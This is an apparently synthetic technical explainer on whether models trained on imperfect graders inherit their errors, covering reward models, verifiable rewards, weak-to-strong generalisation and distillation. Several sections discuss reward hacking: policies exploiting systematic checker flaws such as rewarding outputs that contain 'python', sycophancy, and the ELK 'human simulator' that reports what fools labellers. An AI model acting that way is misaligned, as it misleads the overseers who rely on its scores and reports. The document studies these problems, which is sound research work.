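# Whether trained models fully capture a grader's judgement and generalise beyond it

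## What a grader is and what it would mean to capture one

Developers shape most current AI models partly by grading them. A language model first learns to predict text from a very large body of writing, a stage called pretraining. Developers then set it tasks, have a grader score or label the answers, and adjust the model based on these verdicts. The grader may be a person, another model or a short program, and in practice it makes mistakes. A human rater may prefer a confident answer to a correct one, and a program may reject "0.5" because its answer key has "1/2". The model learns only from the verdicts, not from the intention behind them, so it may pick up the grader's mistakes along with its good judgement, including preferences nobody knew the grader had. It may also end up better than the grader, and the other half of the subject is when that happens.

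### Kinds of grader, and two ways to train on them

Human raters usually read two answers to the same request and pick the better one. Their time is expensive, so developers often collect a limited number of these choices and use them to train a reward model, which predicts which answer people would prefer. Developers then use the model's scores in place of human judgements. This adds a second source of error, because raters can pick the worse answer and the reward model can mispredict what they would pick. An AI judge is a language model that evaluates an answer, often using a written list of criteria. A checking program compares a final answer with a known one, runs code against unit tests (small automatic checks that the code does what it should) or verifies a formal proof. The checking program's score is called a verifiable reward.

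All of these graders fail, in different ways. Harris, Corra and colleagues (2026) note in *Evaluation-Conditioned Training* that human raters have limits, automated reward functions cover only a small part of what a model might do, and AI judges have biases of their own. Checking programs also fail, although many researchers have treated them as an exception. Gupta and Joshi (2026) collect the evidence in *Checking the Checkers*, a survey of 58 studies. In one audit, four configurations of widely used mathematics checkers accepted between 53.8% and 95.2% of answers that were mathematically identical to the reference. Even a proof checker certifies only that a proof establishes the formal statement, which may not say what its writer meant. Theoretical work often treats the grader as an oracle, meaning that it is fixed and always available, but not necessarily right.

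Developers can use a grader to train a second model, the student, by having it copy the grader's labels. The grader, here called the supervisor, first labels a set of inputs. Training then adjusts the student to reduce the loss, a number that measures the mismatch between the student's outputs and the supervisor's labels.

The alternative is reinforcement learning, in which the model (now called a policy) produces its own outputs, the grader scores them, and training makes the high-scoring ones more likely. With human raters or a reward model behind the score, this is reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF. With a checking program it is reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, or RLVR. In a common version of RLVR, the policy writes several answers to one problem and the checker gives each a reward *r* of 1 or 0. Training then computes an "advantage" for each answer:

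$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \text{mean}(r)}{\text{std}(r)}$$

Suppose the policy writes four answers and the checker accepts one. The mean reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation about 0.43, so the accepted answer has an advantage of about 1.73 and the other three about −0.58 each. Training raises the probability of the accepted answer and lowers that of the rest. The calculation doesn't depend on whether the accepted answer was correct so, as Gupta and Joshi note, the method amplifies whatever the checker accepts, including wrong answers.

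The two methods expose different parts of the grader. A student that copies labels learns from the grader's verdicts on inputs that somebody chose. A policy produces the outputs that the grader judges, and as the policy changes, it can start producing outputs that the grader judges much less accurately than those at the start.

### Three meanings of "capture"

A village cake competition might have the same judge every year, who prefers sweeter cakes but has never said so and may not know it.

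One spectator has watched the contest for ten years and can predict the judge's scores, but he has never baked anything and has no wish to please her. One baker uses her grandmother's recipe, which happens to be very sweet. She wins most years without knowing why, and she could not guess the score of anybody else's cake. A third villager thinks of little but the judge. He has noticed that she likes sweet cakes and adjusts every recipe to suit, but he knows nothing else about her taste and burns his cakes. He predicts other people's scores poorly and his own cakes lose, yet his beliefs about her taste guide everything he does in the kitchen.

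A trained model can capture a grader in three senses. It may predict the grader's verdicts, as a reward model does for human raters. The usual measure of this is agreement, the share of inputs on which the model gives the grader's verdict, right or wrong. A model may also produce what the grader scores highly, which requires only habits that training has made frequent. Or it may hold an internal picture of the grader and choose its behaviour accordingly, which is called reward-seeking. Evidence for one of these is weak evidence for the others. In particular, a high score doesn't show whether the policy is acting from habit or seeking reward, a difference that would appear once the grader was absent.

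In 2022 Eliezer Yudkowsky, co-founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, published *AGI Ruin*, a list of reasons to expect AI alignment to fail. He argued that training a model hard on an exact loss function does not create an internal representation of that function which the model continues to pursue in new circumstances. His evidence is human evolution, in which natural selection optimised for the spread of genes and produced people who use contraception. That is a single case, and selection on genomes differs from the training of a neural network in many ways. But the analogy isn't needed for the more modest point that many internal arrangements can produce the same outputs on the training tasks, and so have the same loss.

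### Random and systematic error

How much of a grader's error a model *could* learn depends on the kind of error. *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse* (Egashira, Vero and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes random from systematic errors in checkers, and the distinction applies to graders in general. Among outputs that a perfect grader would give the same verdict, errors are random if their probability does not depend on the query or the output, and systematic if it does. A tired rater who sometimes clicks the wrong button makes random errors, while one who favours long answers makes systematic errors.

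A little algebra shows what random error does to reinforcement learning. Let the grader accept wrong answers at a rate ρ⁺ (false positives) and reject right ones at a rate ρ⁻ (false negatives). A wrong answer then earns ρ⁺ on average and a right one 1 − ρ⁻, so the gap between them is

$$J = 1 - \rho^{+} - \rho^{-}$$

With 10% false positives and 20% false negatives, wrong answers score 0.1 on average and right answers 0.8. The gap shrinks from 1 to 0.7, but right answers still score higher. No feature of the answer, such as its length or wording, predicts where the grader will make mistakes, so a model can raise its expected score only by being right more often. (If the two rates add up to more than 1, wrong answers score higher and training pushes towards them, but a grader that bad is worse than random guessing.) A student model that copies the labels can still memorise individual wrong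 ones, but it can't generalise from them to new inputs because the errors follow no rule.

Systematic errors follow a rule. Egashira and colleagues built several into an otherwise perfect checker for long decimal sums. One version accepted any output that contained the word "python", another accepted wrong answers that were close enough to the right one, and a third rejected correct answers that used a common marker for typeset formulas. A policy that happens to write "python" is rewarded every time and can learn to keep writing it, and one that keeps losing points over the formula marker can learn to leave it out. The error rate stays constant through training when errors are random, but it can change when they are systematic, because it then depends on the policy's behaviour.

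Much of the reassuring evidence about noisy graders concerns random errors. *An Imperfect Verifier is Good Enough* (2026), for example, trains coding models on corrupted test results, but in its controlled experiments it redraws the corruption each time training returns to a problem, and it says that this does not model a checker's persistent blind spots. Real graders have such blind spots, so a result about random errors applies to them only to the extent that their mistakes resemble random ones.

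The definition also depends on a "true verdict", which somebody has to decide. A right answer reached through faulty reasoning deserves its reward if the aim is a correct final answer, but as Gupta and Joshi point out, that reward is a false positive if the aim is sound reasoning. Questions of taste or values may have no answer key, so people can disagree about whether a grader's consistent preference is an error or part of its judgement.

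### The argument that models will capture everything

The best-known statement of this worry comes from the Alignment Research Center. *Eliciting latent knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021) describes an imaginary AI that guards a diamond in a vault. One part of the AI, the predictor, works out what the vault's camera will show after any sequence of actions. To do this well, it has to keep track of what happens in the room, including whether a thief swaps the diamond for a convincing fake. The developers want to learn of such a theft, so they add a second part, the reporter, which answers questions such as "Is the diamond still in the room?" They train the reporter on scenes that people have watched and labelled.

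Training could produce either of two reporters. The *direct translator* puts the predictor's information about the diamond into human terms. The *human simulator* works out what a person watching the predicted video would conclude and gives that as its answer. When the fake goes in, the direct translator answers no, but the human simulator answers yes.

On scenes that people judge correctly, the human simulator and the direct translator give the same answers and have the same loss, so the labels cannot favour the direct translator, which is the honest reporter. When the labellers make a mistake, for example over a good fake, the human simulator reproduces the mistake and matches the label, while the direct translator gives the true answer, which training counts as wrong. Any systematic error in the labels has this effect, so fitting the labels more closely increases the pressure towards the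 simulator.

Preferring the simpler reporter may fail to select the direct translator over the human simulator, as Christiano and colleagues point out. The direct translator might seem simpler because it needs only a mapping from the predictor's concepts to ours, whereas the human simulator needs a whole model of how people draw conclusions. But the mapping grows with the predictor, while the model of people stays the same size. If a very large predictor represents the world as atoms or fields, picking out "the diamond" in those terms could take more machinery than imitating a person.

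Christiano and colleagues work on the worst case, so they reject a training method as soon as they can describe one coherent situation in which it fails, however unlikely. They show that the loss does not rule out the human simulator, but say only that it is not obvious which reporter would actually result from training.

Yudkowsky gives a reason to think the simulator likely. Human raters, in the words of the MIRI list, make "regular, compactly describable, predictable errors". A model that has learned these regularities will predict ratings better than one that has learned only which answers are good. Training selects for better prediction, so it selects for something closer to a theory of the raters' psychology, and that theory assigns high scores to the cases that fool them. A policy that maximises those scores will then seek out such cases. The argument is strong for a system that perfectly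 learns and perfectly maximises what raters reward, but real training does neither. It also depends heavily on the errors being "compactly describable", since a long list of unrelated quirks would be much harder to learn than one short rule.

### The argument that they will not

Training data are finite, and learning a quirk costs something. Marty, Elmoznino and colleagues (2026), in *A Compression Perspective on Simplicity Bias*, make the trade exact. They treat a learner as a compressor that looks for the shortest total description of its data:

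$$\text{total cost} = L(p) + N \cdot D(p)$$

Here *L(p)* is the number of bits needed to describe the model *p*, *N* is the number of training examples, and *D(p)* is the average number of extra bits needed per example because the model's predictions are imperfect. The total includes *L(p)* only once but *D(p)* for every example. Suppose a grader's quirk takes 1,000 bits to describe and knowing it saves an average of 0.01 bits per label. Learning the quirk then reduces the total only if there are more than 100,000 labels. With fewer, the best compressor leaves the quirk out and treats the affected labels as noise.

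Marty and colleagues tested the theory on images of handwritten digits, where a network had to say whether the digit was smaller or greater than 5. Each image also had a colour, which was an easy but unreliable clue, and a small watermark, which was a very good clue but required memorising many arbitrary patterns. As the amount of data grew, the networks changed which features they relied on, as the theory predicts. When colour was the alternative to shape, they used colour first and switched to the digit's shape later. When watermarks were the alternative, they relied on shape until there were enough examples to make memorising the watermarks worthwhile.

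Limited data protect against a complicated quirk in a grader, as with the watermark, but the learner's preference for simplicity does harm when the quirk is simple, as with the colour. "Longer answers are better" is a far shorter rule than "accurate answers are better", so a learner may well find it first. Harris and colleagues give sycophancy, the habit of telling users what they want to hear, as an example of a crude rule that removes a lot of loss at once. Which errors a student learns also depends on what it can represent. *Accuracy Is Not Value* (Li and Cai, 2026) shows that a linear learner inherits the supervisor's errors that it can represent and may filter out the rest.

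Theory also doesn't guarantee that a simple fit is correct. *Benign interpolation and Occam's razor* (2026) points out that classical learning theory proves a link between simplicity and good generalisation for whole classes of models. Newer explanations of why neural networks generalise appeal to the simplicity of the individual model, and nobody has proved a comparable link there.

Pretraining may favour the intended concept more than simplicity alone would. In *Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, Burns, Izmailov and colleagues (2023) trained strong models on labels from weaker ones, and they described two possible outcomes before running any experiments. The student might imitate its supervisor, errors included, since it is trained to match the supervisor's labels. Or it might learn the intended task, because a model that can write complicated code presumably already has some grasp of whether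 code does what the user wanted. The labels then only have to indicate which concept is meant, not teach it, and flawed labels can do that. In terms of the compression account, pretraining shortens the description of the intended concept, while the supervisor's peculiarities still have to be described in full.

If training favours the intended concept in this way, a few bad labels will not change that. Christiano and colleagues say that if an honest reporter takes 10,000 examples to learn, training should still produce one at any error rate well below one in 10,000. They were more hopeful about cleaning up or tolerating bad data than about getting training to favour the intended concept in the first place.

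Pretraining can also push a model towards the grader's judgement. Human writing contains a lot of evidence about how people judge, what impresses them and what they overlook. A model that has learned this already has a concept of "what a rater would approve of", which may be as easy for training to pick out as "correct". Burns and colleagues raise this as a weakness of their own experiments. Their students did imitate some of the supervisor's errors, but they had not been pretrained to predict the mistakes of small models, whereas future models will probably be very good at predicting human mistakes. Neither argument can establish, without measurements, which concept is easier for a particular model to learn from a particular grader.

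## Comparing a trained model with its grader

To measure how much of a grader's judgement a model has learned, a developer needs inputs whose correct answers came from a source other than the grader. The developer keeps these inputs out of training, has both the grader and the trained model judge each one, and compares their verdicts with the correct answers. This gives the model's accuracy, its overall agreement with the grader, its agreement on inputs the grader judged correctly, and its agreement on inputs the grader got wrong. Only the last measures how many of the grader's errors the model repeats.

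### A worked example

Suppose the held-out set has 1,000 yes/no questions and the grader is right on 800 of them. The student gives the grader's answer on 760 of those 800, and on 120 of the 200 that the grader gets wrong.

| | Grader right (800) | Grader wrong (200) |
|---|---|---|
| Student agrees | 760, student right | 120, student wrong |
| Student disagrees | 40, student wrong | 80, student right |

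The student and the grader agree on 880 of the 1,000 questions, or 88%. Both are right on 760. The student is also right on the 80 questions where it disagrees with a wrong answer from the grader, because each question is yes/no. Its total is therefore 840, or 84%, which is four points higher than the grader's. The student copies 60% of the grader's errors but still scores higher because it corrects the other 80 and adds only 40 of its own.

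In general, let *a* be the grader's accuracy, *c* the student's agreement where the grader is right, and *w* its agreement where the grader is wrong. For yes/no questions,

$$\text{agreement} = ac + (1-a)w, \qquad \text{accuracy} = ac + (1-a)(1-w)$$

The student overtakes the grader when the errors it corrects, (1 − *a*)(1 − *w*), outnumber the right verdicts it spoils, *a*(1 − *c*). This gets harder as the grader improves. If the grader is 95% accurate and the student departs from 6% of its correct verdicts, the student ends up behind even if it corrects every single error. (With more than two possible answers, a student can disagree with a wrong grader and still be wrong, so the second formula fails and the student's accuracy has to come straight from the answer key.)

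Students with the same accuracy can differ a lot in what they have copied. All three students below score 84% with the same grader:

| Student | Right verdicts kept (of 800) | Errors copied (of 200) | Agreement | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 800 | 160 | 96% | 84% |
| B | 760 | 120 | 88% | 84% |
| C | 720 | 80 | 80% | 84% |

The difference matters if the developer plans to keep using the grader to check the finished model. The grader makes all 160 of student A's errors too, so it would catch none of them, but it would catch half of student C's errors.

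Measuring the split takes a bigger test set than measuring accuracy, because it uses only the questions the grader gets wrong. With 200 errors, the 60% figure has a standard error of about 3.5 points. A grader that is 95% accurate makes 50 errors in 1,000 questions, so the developer would need 4,000 questions for the same precision.

The answer key can also be wrong, especially if an AI model wrote it because correct answers are expensive. A key from a model that resembles the grader would hide the errors the two have in common. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (Goel, Strüber and colleagues, 2025) tested nine AI judges that marked other models' exam answers without a key. Every judge gave higher marks to models whose mistakes resembled its own, even after controlling for accuracy. One large Qwen judge rated a small Qwen model 71% correct and a much larger Llama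 model 67%. On the multiple-choice version of the exam, which had a key, the small Qwen model scored 41% and the Llama model 51%.

### Agreement without copying

Two models can agree often simply because both are usually right. As Goel and colleagues point out, two independent models with 90% accuracy agree on at least 81% of questions by chance, whereas for two models with 50% accuracy the minimum is 25%. An existing measure called error consistency corrects for this:

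$$k = \frac{c_{\text{obs}} - c_{\text{exp}}}{1 - c_{\text{exp}}}$$

Here *c*<sub>obs</sub> is the share of questions on which the two models are both right or both wrong, and *c*<sub>exp</sub> is the share expected from two independent models with the same accuracies. In the worked example, *c*<sub>obs</sub> is 0.88 and *c*<sub>exp</sub> is 0.8 × 0.84 + 0.2 × 0.16 = 0.704, so *k* is about 0.59. An independent student with 84% accuracy would have shared about 32 of the grader's 200 errors, but the student in the example shared 120. Goel and colleagues' own measure, CAPA, refines *k* for multiple-choice questions by treating two different wrong answers as a disagreement and accounting for each model's confidence.

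Independence is an unrealistic baseline because difficult questions tend to be difficult for everyone. A student that had never seen the grader's labels would probably still share more than 32 of the grader's errors. A better baseline is a control model, which is a second copy of the student trained on correct labels or on labels from an unrelated grader. The developer counts how often the control gives the first grader's wrong answers. If the control shares 70 of the grader's 200 errors, the grader's labels account for only about 50 of the 120 that the student shares.

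*Does Knowledge Distillation Really Work?* (Stanton, Izmailov and colleagues, 2021) illustrates how a model can agree with a supervisor without having learned from it. Suppose three unrelated models are 55%, 75% and 95% accurate. The weakest can agree with the strongest on at most 60% of inputs, while the middle one must agree with it on at least 70%, even though neither has learned anything from it. Stanton and colleagues therefore trained a second student in the same way from an independent supervisor. These unrelated students often agreed with the first supervisor nearly as well as the student trained on its labels.

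### Performance gap recovered

The four numbers describe what the student copied. A fifth, the performance gap recovered or PGR, describes how much of the possible improvement it achieved. Burns and colleagues defined it for the case in which the student is a stronger model than its supervisor:

$$\text{PGR} = \frac{\text{student} - \text{supervisor}}{\text{ceiling} - \text{supervisor}}$$

The ceiling is the score the same strong model gets after training on correct labels. If the supervisor scores 60%, the student 70% and the ceiling is 80%, PGR is (70 − 60) / (80 − 60) = 0.5. A student that scores the same as its supervisor has a PGR of 0.

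In one of their side experiments, the supervisor was AlexNet, an image classifier from 2012 that labelled 56.6% of test photographs correctly. The students were simple classifiers on top of DINO, a family of vision models that had learned from images without any labels. A large DINO model reached 64.2% accuracy when trained on AlexNet's labels and 74.9% when trained on correct ones, for a PGR of 0.42. A smaller one reached 60.7% and 63.7% respectively, for a PGR of 0.58. The smaller model was less accurate with AlexNet's labels but had the higher PGR, because its accuracy with correct labels was also lower.

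PGR is also unstable when the gap is small. *How to Mitigate Overfitting in Weak-to-strong Generalization?* (2025) used a mathematics test of 500 questions, on which the supervisor scored 11.4% and the ceiling model 19.6%. The gap is 8.2 points and each question is worth 0.2, so PGR changes by about 0.24 if the student gets ten more or ten fewer questions right. On a test ten times as long, the same two models scored 9.3% and 20.1%, a gap of 10.8 points, which is almost a third wider regardless of how the student performs.

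The ceiling is not a true limit either. A weak supervisor may know things that the strong model doesn't, and Goel and colleagues found that a student able to combine both kinds of knowledge could exceed the ceiling estimated by training on correct labels. PGR can therefore be greater than 1. Like accuracy, PGR doesn't show which errors the student copied. With a ceiling of 90%, students A, B and C all have a PGR of 0.4.

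### Students that could match their supervisor and did not

It should be easiest to see whether training on a grader's labels reliably produces a copy of the grader when the student clearly has the capacity to be one. Knowledge distillation trains a student to match a supervisor's full output, including the probability the supervisor gives to each possible answer. The distillation literature calls the supervisor a teacher and calls the student's agreement with it fidelity. The teacher is usually the larger and better model, but Stanton and colleagues also studied students with the same architecture as their teacher. In their main experiments, the students saw no correct labels.

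On an easy task, the student became a near-copy of its supervisor. The supervisor was a tiny network that had learned handwritten digits from 200 images and was about 85% accurate. After training on the supervisor's labels for several hundred thousand images, the student agreed with it on over 99% of test images. Since the supervisor was wrong on about 15% of images and the student disagreed with it on less than 1%, the student must have copied more than nine-tenths of its errors.

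With a larger network and a harder task, however, the result was different. On CIFAR-100, a set of small photographs in 100 categories, the student agreed with its supervisor on fewer than 80% of test images, even when Stanton and colleagues added 50,000 synthetic images to the training set. With little data, the student was more accurate than its supervisor. More data raised their agreement but lowered the student's accuracy towards the supervisor's. A perfect copy would have had the supervisor's accuracy, so the student's advantage came from copying imperfectly.

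Lack of capacity couldn't explain the low agreement, because the networks had the same architecture. Stanton and colleagues also found low agreement when they used another architecture, a much larger image collection or film reviews. The remaining possible explanations were the data and the training process.

More varied data helped only slightly. When the supervisor was an average of five networks, ordinary crops and flips of the training images gave 84.5% agreement with it, and the best of the more elaborate schemes gave 86%. Using images that the supervisor had never trained on did no better.

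The training process was the main obstacle. When the images were heavily altered, the student agreed with its supervisor on only 60% of its training images. In a simpler set-up, agreement on the training images was 79% after 300 passes through the data and only 83% after 5,000. The supervisor's own weights would have given a perfect match, so Stanton and colleagues started the student from a blend of those weights and random ones. Training settled on a poor match when the supervisor's weights made up a quarter of the blend, but reached nearly 100% agreement when they made up three-eighths.

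This makes distillation a weak way to achieve perfect imitation, but agreement can still be useful. In *Revisiting Knowledge Distillation*, Lanzillotta, Sarnthein and colleagues (2025) varied how much data the student received, while the supervisor was trained on the full set. With a tenth of CIFAR-100, a student trained on correct labels reached 35% accuracy, and one trained on the supervisor's outputs scored 25 percentage points higher. With the full set, the gain was 2 points. Agreement never reached 100%, but across datasets and data sizes, the students that gained the most accuracy were those whose agreement with the supervisor most exceeded that of a label-trained control.

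The two results are compatible if we account for the supervisor's advantage over the student. Lanzillotta and colleagues' supervisors had seen far more data than the students, so moving towards them nearly always improved the students. When Stanton and colleagues replaced the single supervisor with a more accurate group of three networks, agreement and accuracy also rose together. A student can learn little from an equally good supervisor except that supervisor's errors. The link is less clear in language models, where *On the Generalization vs Fidelity Paradox in Knowledge Distillation* (2025) found only a weak and statistically insignificant correlation between a student's agreement with its supervisor and its performance.

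### Do errors transfer more easily than correct answers?

Overall agreement can rise because the student has learned more of what the supervisor knows or more of what it gets wrong. Mason-Williams, Mason-Williams and Yannakoudakis (2025), in *A Functional Perspective on Knowledge Distillation in Neural Networks*, separated the two across more than 4,000 trained models for images, audio and text. They compared each student with control models and computed

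$$\Delta_{\text{correct}} = A_{\text{correct}}(\text{student}) - A_{\text{correct}}(\text{control})$$

$$\Delta_{\text{incorrect}} = A_{\text{incorrect}}(\text{student}) - A_{\text{incorrect}}(\text{control})$$

where *A* is agreement with the supervisor on the inputs it got right or wrong. One control started from the same weights and trained on correct labels in a different order. The other went through the same distillation procedure, but with the supervisor's output replaced by equal probabilities for every answer, which carry no information.

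Often the student was hardly closer to its supervisor than the controls were. Where it was clearly closer, agreement on errors had usually risen more than agreement on correct answers. In one image experiment the supervisors were about 64% accurate, and students that relied heavily on their outputs agreed with about 12 percentage points more of their errors than the best control did. Agreement on correct answers rose far less. The students' accuracy barely moved, and the control with the uninformative targets did better than any of them. So a student that improves under distillation hasn't necessarily learned anything from its supervisor. (This can't be the whole explanation of distillation, since Lanzillotta and colleagues found that a similar softening of the labels gained less than half a point where real supervision gained 25.)

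Part of the asymmetry may arise because agreement on the supervisor's correct answers has little room to rise. Control models are often right themselves, so they already give most of those answers. Percentages also don't show that a good supervisor is right far more often than it is wrong. If a supervisor gives 950 correct answers and 50 wrong ones, a one-point rise in agreement on the correct answers adds about 10 matches, while a ten-point rise on the errors adds 5.

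At the Large Hadron Collider, classifiers decide whether a spray of particles came from a top quark or from something more common. Agarwal, Khare and Kumar (2026), in *How Far Can Foundation Models Be Distilled for Efficient Jet Tagging?*, trained five small classifiers (students) from each of six larger ones (supervisors). In all 30 pairings, the student repeated more of its supervisor's false alarms than it did when trained without a supervisor. When two supervisors disagreed about an event, students tended to follow their own, which is good evidence that they were copying it and not just finding the same events difficult. But supervision also removed more false alarms than it added for every student, because the student learned from the much larger number of events that the supervisor had classified correctly.

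The exception was a group of top-quark events on which the supervisor was least confident and was wrong about half the time. On these events, a student trained without a supervisor did better than the supervisor, and distillation made the student more likely to repeat the supervisor's mistakes. Agarwal and colleagues gave their students correct labels as well as the supervisor's outputs. Someone training only on a grader's verdicts would not have those labels.

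### Weak supervisors and strong students

In most of these experiments the supervisor was at least as capable as the student. In 2023, Burns and colleagues at OpenAI used a supervisor weaker than the student, to imitate a future in which people supervise models more capable than themselves. Their models are now far less capable than the best current ones, but later work still uses their design.

"Weak-to-Strong Generalization" (Burns et al., 2023) used pretrained models from the GPT-4 family, the largest of which had used about ten million times as much computation as the smallest. A small model trained on correct labels for half of a dataset, then labelled the other half. One copy of a larger model trained on those labels, and another trained on correct labels to provide a ceiling for comparison. The experiments covered 22 datasets of yes/no language questions on subjects from ethics to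 science, chess puzzles that required finding the best move, and the human preference data used to train ChatGPT's reward models.

Students beat their supervisors in almost every pairing, but by very different margins:

| Task | PGR with plain training | What raised it |
|---|---|---|
| Language questions | Over 20% even with very weak supervisors, often over 50% for the largest students | An added loss term that rewards confidence |
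| Chess puzzles | Near zero with the smallest supervisors, over 40% when the gap was small | Passing the labels up through models of intermediate size |
| ChatGPT preferences | About 10%, almost never above 20% | First training the student to predict the text of the conversations, which added roughly 10 to 20 points |

With the supervisor held fixed, larger students recovered more of the gap on language questions but less on chess. The poor result on preferences is the most troubling for developers who rely on reward models. Burns and colleagues left its cause an open question.

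They also measured copying directly. With plain training, the student's agreement with its supervisor was often higher than the supervisor's accuracy, which proves that the student had copied or shared some of the supervisor's errors. If a supervisor is right on 80% of inputs and the student agrees with it on 88%, both must make the same error on at least 8% of inputs.

The student copied more of its supervisor's mistakes as training went on. When it was much stronger than its supervisor, its accuracy against the correct answers often rose at first and then fell, well before it had gone through the training data once. Ordinary overfitting comes from seeing the same examples repeatedly, but this student was learning the supervisor's mistakes as a pattern from examples that were all new. Stopping at the best moment would have raised PGR by about 5 percentage points on the preference task and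 about 15 on the language questions. But finding that moment took correct labels, which a developer would not have in the situation the experiment imitated. Stopping when agreement with the *supervisor* peaked recovered only about a third of the gain on the language questions.

Larger students, however, agreed less with their supervisor's errors than smaller students did, even though they had more capacity to learn them and trained on the same labels. Burns and colleagues suggest that it is hard for pretrained models to fit the errors of other, smaller models when data are limited. They cite Stanton and colleagues, who had difficulty getting networks to match each other.

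They also found that the students' internal activity contained more correct information than their answers showed. They froze models trained on weak labels and used correct labels to fit a simple linear classifier to the models' internal activity. The classifier averaged 78% accuracy, compared with 72% for the same kind of classifier on the original pretrained models and 82% for full training on correct labels. Training on flawed labels had apparently made the right answers easier to extract, including on questions where the student repeated the supervisor's error.

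### Why unlimited data should give perfect imitation

Burns and colleagues remark that with infinite training data, a model trained simply to fit the weak labels should imitate them perfectly and have a PGR of zero, even though more data usually makes a model better.

The reason is that the supervisor is a fixed model that always gives the same input the same label, so its mistakes are part of a single consistent function. With a few thousand examples, many functions fit the labels about equally well, including the true answer with some exceptions, and pretraining can bias the student towards the truth. Each additional example of a systematic mistake favours the supervisor's function over the truth. In the limit, only a student that reproduces the supervisor on every kind of input has the lowest possible loss. Marty and colleagues' compression account leads to the same conclusion, since any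 quirk is worth learning with enough examples.

The argument assumes that the student can represent the supervisor's function and that training finds the best fit. Stanton and colleagues' digit experiment nearly met both conditions, and the student became a near-perfect copy of the supervisor. In their photograph experiments, training did not find the best fit, so real training may fall well short of imitating the supervisor even with a great deal of data. Random errors are another exception to the argument.

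If the argument is right, a student outperforms its grader only when limited data, limited training or some other obstacle keeps it from fitting the grader's verdicts closely. In that case, a single PGR figure may not hold for a longer training run. It is safer to measure how often the student repeats the grader's errors at several points during training. If that rate is still rising at the end while agreement with the grader's correct verdicts has levelled off, more of the same labels will probably make the student worse.

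### Letting the student disagree

The confidence loss was Burns and colleagues' most successful attempt to stop the copying. It adds a second target to the usual one:

$$L = (1-\alpha)\,\text{CE}(f, f_w) + \alpha\,\text{CE}(f, \hat{f})$$

CE is cross-entropy, a standard measure of the mismatch between a prediction and a target. *f* is the student's predicted probability of "yes", *f<sub>w</sub>* is the supervisor's, and *f̂* is the student's prediction rounded to yes or no. Over the first fifth of training, the weight α rises from 0 to 0.75 for the largest students and to 0.5 for the others.

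The formula is equivalent to training on a weighted average of the supervisor's and student's predictions. Suppose the supervisor gives "yes" a probability of 0.2 and the student's answer is yes, which counts as 1. If the student's weight, α, is 0.75, the target becomes 0.25 × 0.2 + 0.75 × 1 = 0.8, so training strengthens the student's answer, whereas training on the supervisor's label alone would have reversed it. Early in training, α is small and the student learns the task from the supervisor's labels. Later, the student can keep its own answer when the two conflict.

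With the smallest supervisor and the largest student, the median PGR on the language questions rose from about 25% to nearly 80%. The gain came from the student agreeing less often with its supervisor, mostly on questions the supervisor got wrong. In a few cases, the student matched the correct answers more often than it matched the supervisor's labels it had trained on. The student also lost less accuracy late in training.

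The method reinforces the student's existing answers, including its mistakes, and it did slightly worse than plain training when the student was only a little stronger than the supervisor. It also requires a rough estimate of how many answers should be yes. Burns and colleagues balanced their datasets and set the rounding threshold so that half of each batch came out as yes. They say this is practical only for tasks with a few possible answers, unlike writing an essay or a program.

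"Weak-to-Strong Generalization" also tests a case where the supervisor's labels are trivial to imitate. Each question included a sentence giving the supervisor's label as somebody's opinion, so the student could simply copy it. Average performance gap recovered (PGR) fell from around 0.2 to 0.002 with plain training, and from around 0.8 to about 0.05 with the confidence loss, although the supervisor's accuracy was unchanged. The large gains therefore depended on the supervisor's errors being hard to predict, and human errors may not be hard to predict.

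### Replications on newer models

EleutherAI, a research group that works with openly available models, replicated OpenAI's basic effect. It used Qwen1.5 with half a billion parameters to supervise Llama 3 with eight billion, and Llama 3 consistently outperformed its supervisor on 21 language datasets. Most changes to the training method didn't help. Only a variant of the confidence loss showed possible signs of a consistent improvement, a much weaker result than OpenAI's jump from 25% to 80%.

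Goel and colleagues repeated the experiment with 12 pairs of open models on 15 datasets and found that students improved more on tasks where they and their supervisor had initially made different mistakes. A supervisor that makes the same mistakes as its student has less to teach it, however accurate the supervisor is. Li and Cai likewise argue that a supervisor's accuracy alone doesn't determine how much a student gains. Goel and colleagues also found that leading models' mistakes had become more alike as the models improved, which would make it harder to find pairs that make different mistakes.

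More recent work includes more testing on inputs unlike those in training. In experiments related to automated searches for better training methods, Anthropic trains models to judge chat replies, mathematical solutions and code, and reports PGR only on held-out data. It uses separate test sets for examples that resemble the training data and examples that don't. For chat, the latter come from different human preference datasets.

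*When In-Distribution Gains Fail* (2026) tested ways of training reward models on weak labels. On data like that used in training, its best method, ANCHOR, did slightly better than a strong reward model trained on correct labels, by 0.11 points on average. On new kinds of data, ANCHOR fell 5.45 points short of a strong model trained on correct labels for that data, and plain training on the weak labels fell 6.37 points short.

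Most of each gap comes from the change in data, not from the weak supervisor. A strong model trained on correct labels from the original data was already 5.22 points short on the new data. Weak labels added another 1.15 points with plain training, 1.05 with a confidence-based method and 0.23 with ANCHOR. A developer who wants to know how much of a gap comes from a flawed grader therefore needs two ceiling models, one trained on correct labels for the original inputs and one on correct labels for the new ones. Without the first, the developer could spend a great deal on a better grader and recover only about one point of a six-point gap.

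## Predicting which of the grader's errors a student inherits

A student that does better than its grader has not learned some of the grader's errors. Random errors may have averaged out, the student may be unable to represent an error, or training may have ended before the student learned it. A developer can partly check whether each of these applies, and so roughly predict which errors a student will inherit.

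### Errors that average out

Suppose five judges answer a yes/no question independently, and each is right 60% of the time. The majority is right if three, four or five of them are:

$$10(0.6)^3(0.4)^2 + 5(0.6)^4(0.4) + (0.6)^5 = 0.346 + 0.259 + 0.078 = 0.683$$

If five judges are each right 60% of the time and make their mistakes independently, their majority is right 68.3% of the time. With 25 such judges, this rises to about 85%. If the five judges always make the same mistakes, their majority is right only 60% of the time, the same as any one of them. Voting lowers accuracy when each judge is wrong more often than right. If five independent judges are each right 40% of the time, their majority is right only 31.7% of the time.

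A student trained on many judges' labels can take this vote without being designed to. When judges disagree about similar questions, the student minimises its loss by learning how often each answer occurs. If it then picks answers at random with those probabilities, it performs like a randomly chosen judge, so its expected score is the average of the judges' scores. It therefore can't beat the best judge, as Zhang, Zhu and colleagues (2024) prove in *Transcendence*. But if it always gives its most probable answer, it gives the majority verdict. This choice is controlled by a setting called temperature. At temperature 1 a model samples from the probabilities it has learned, and near 0 it almost always gives the most probable answer.

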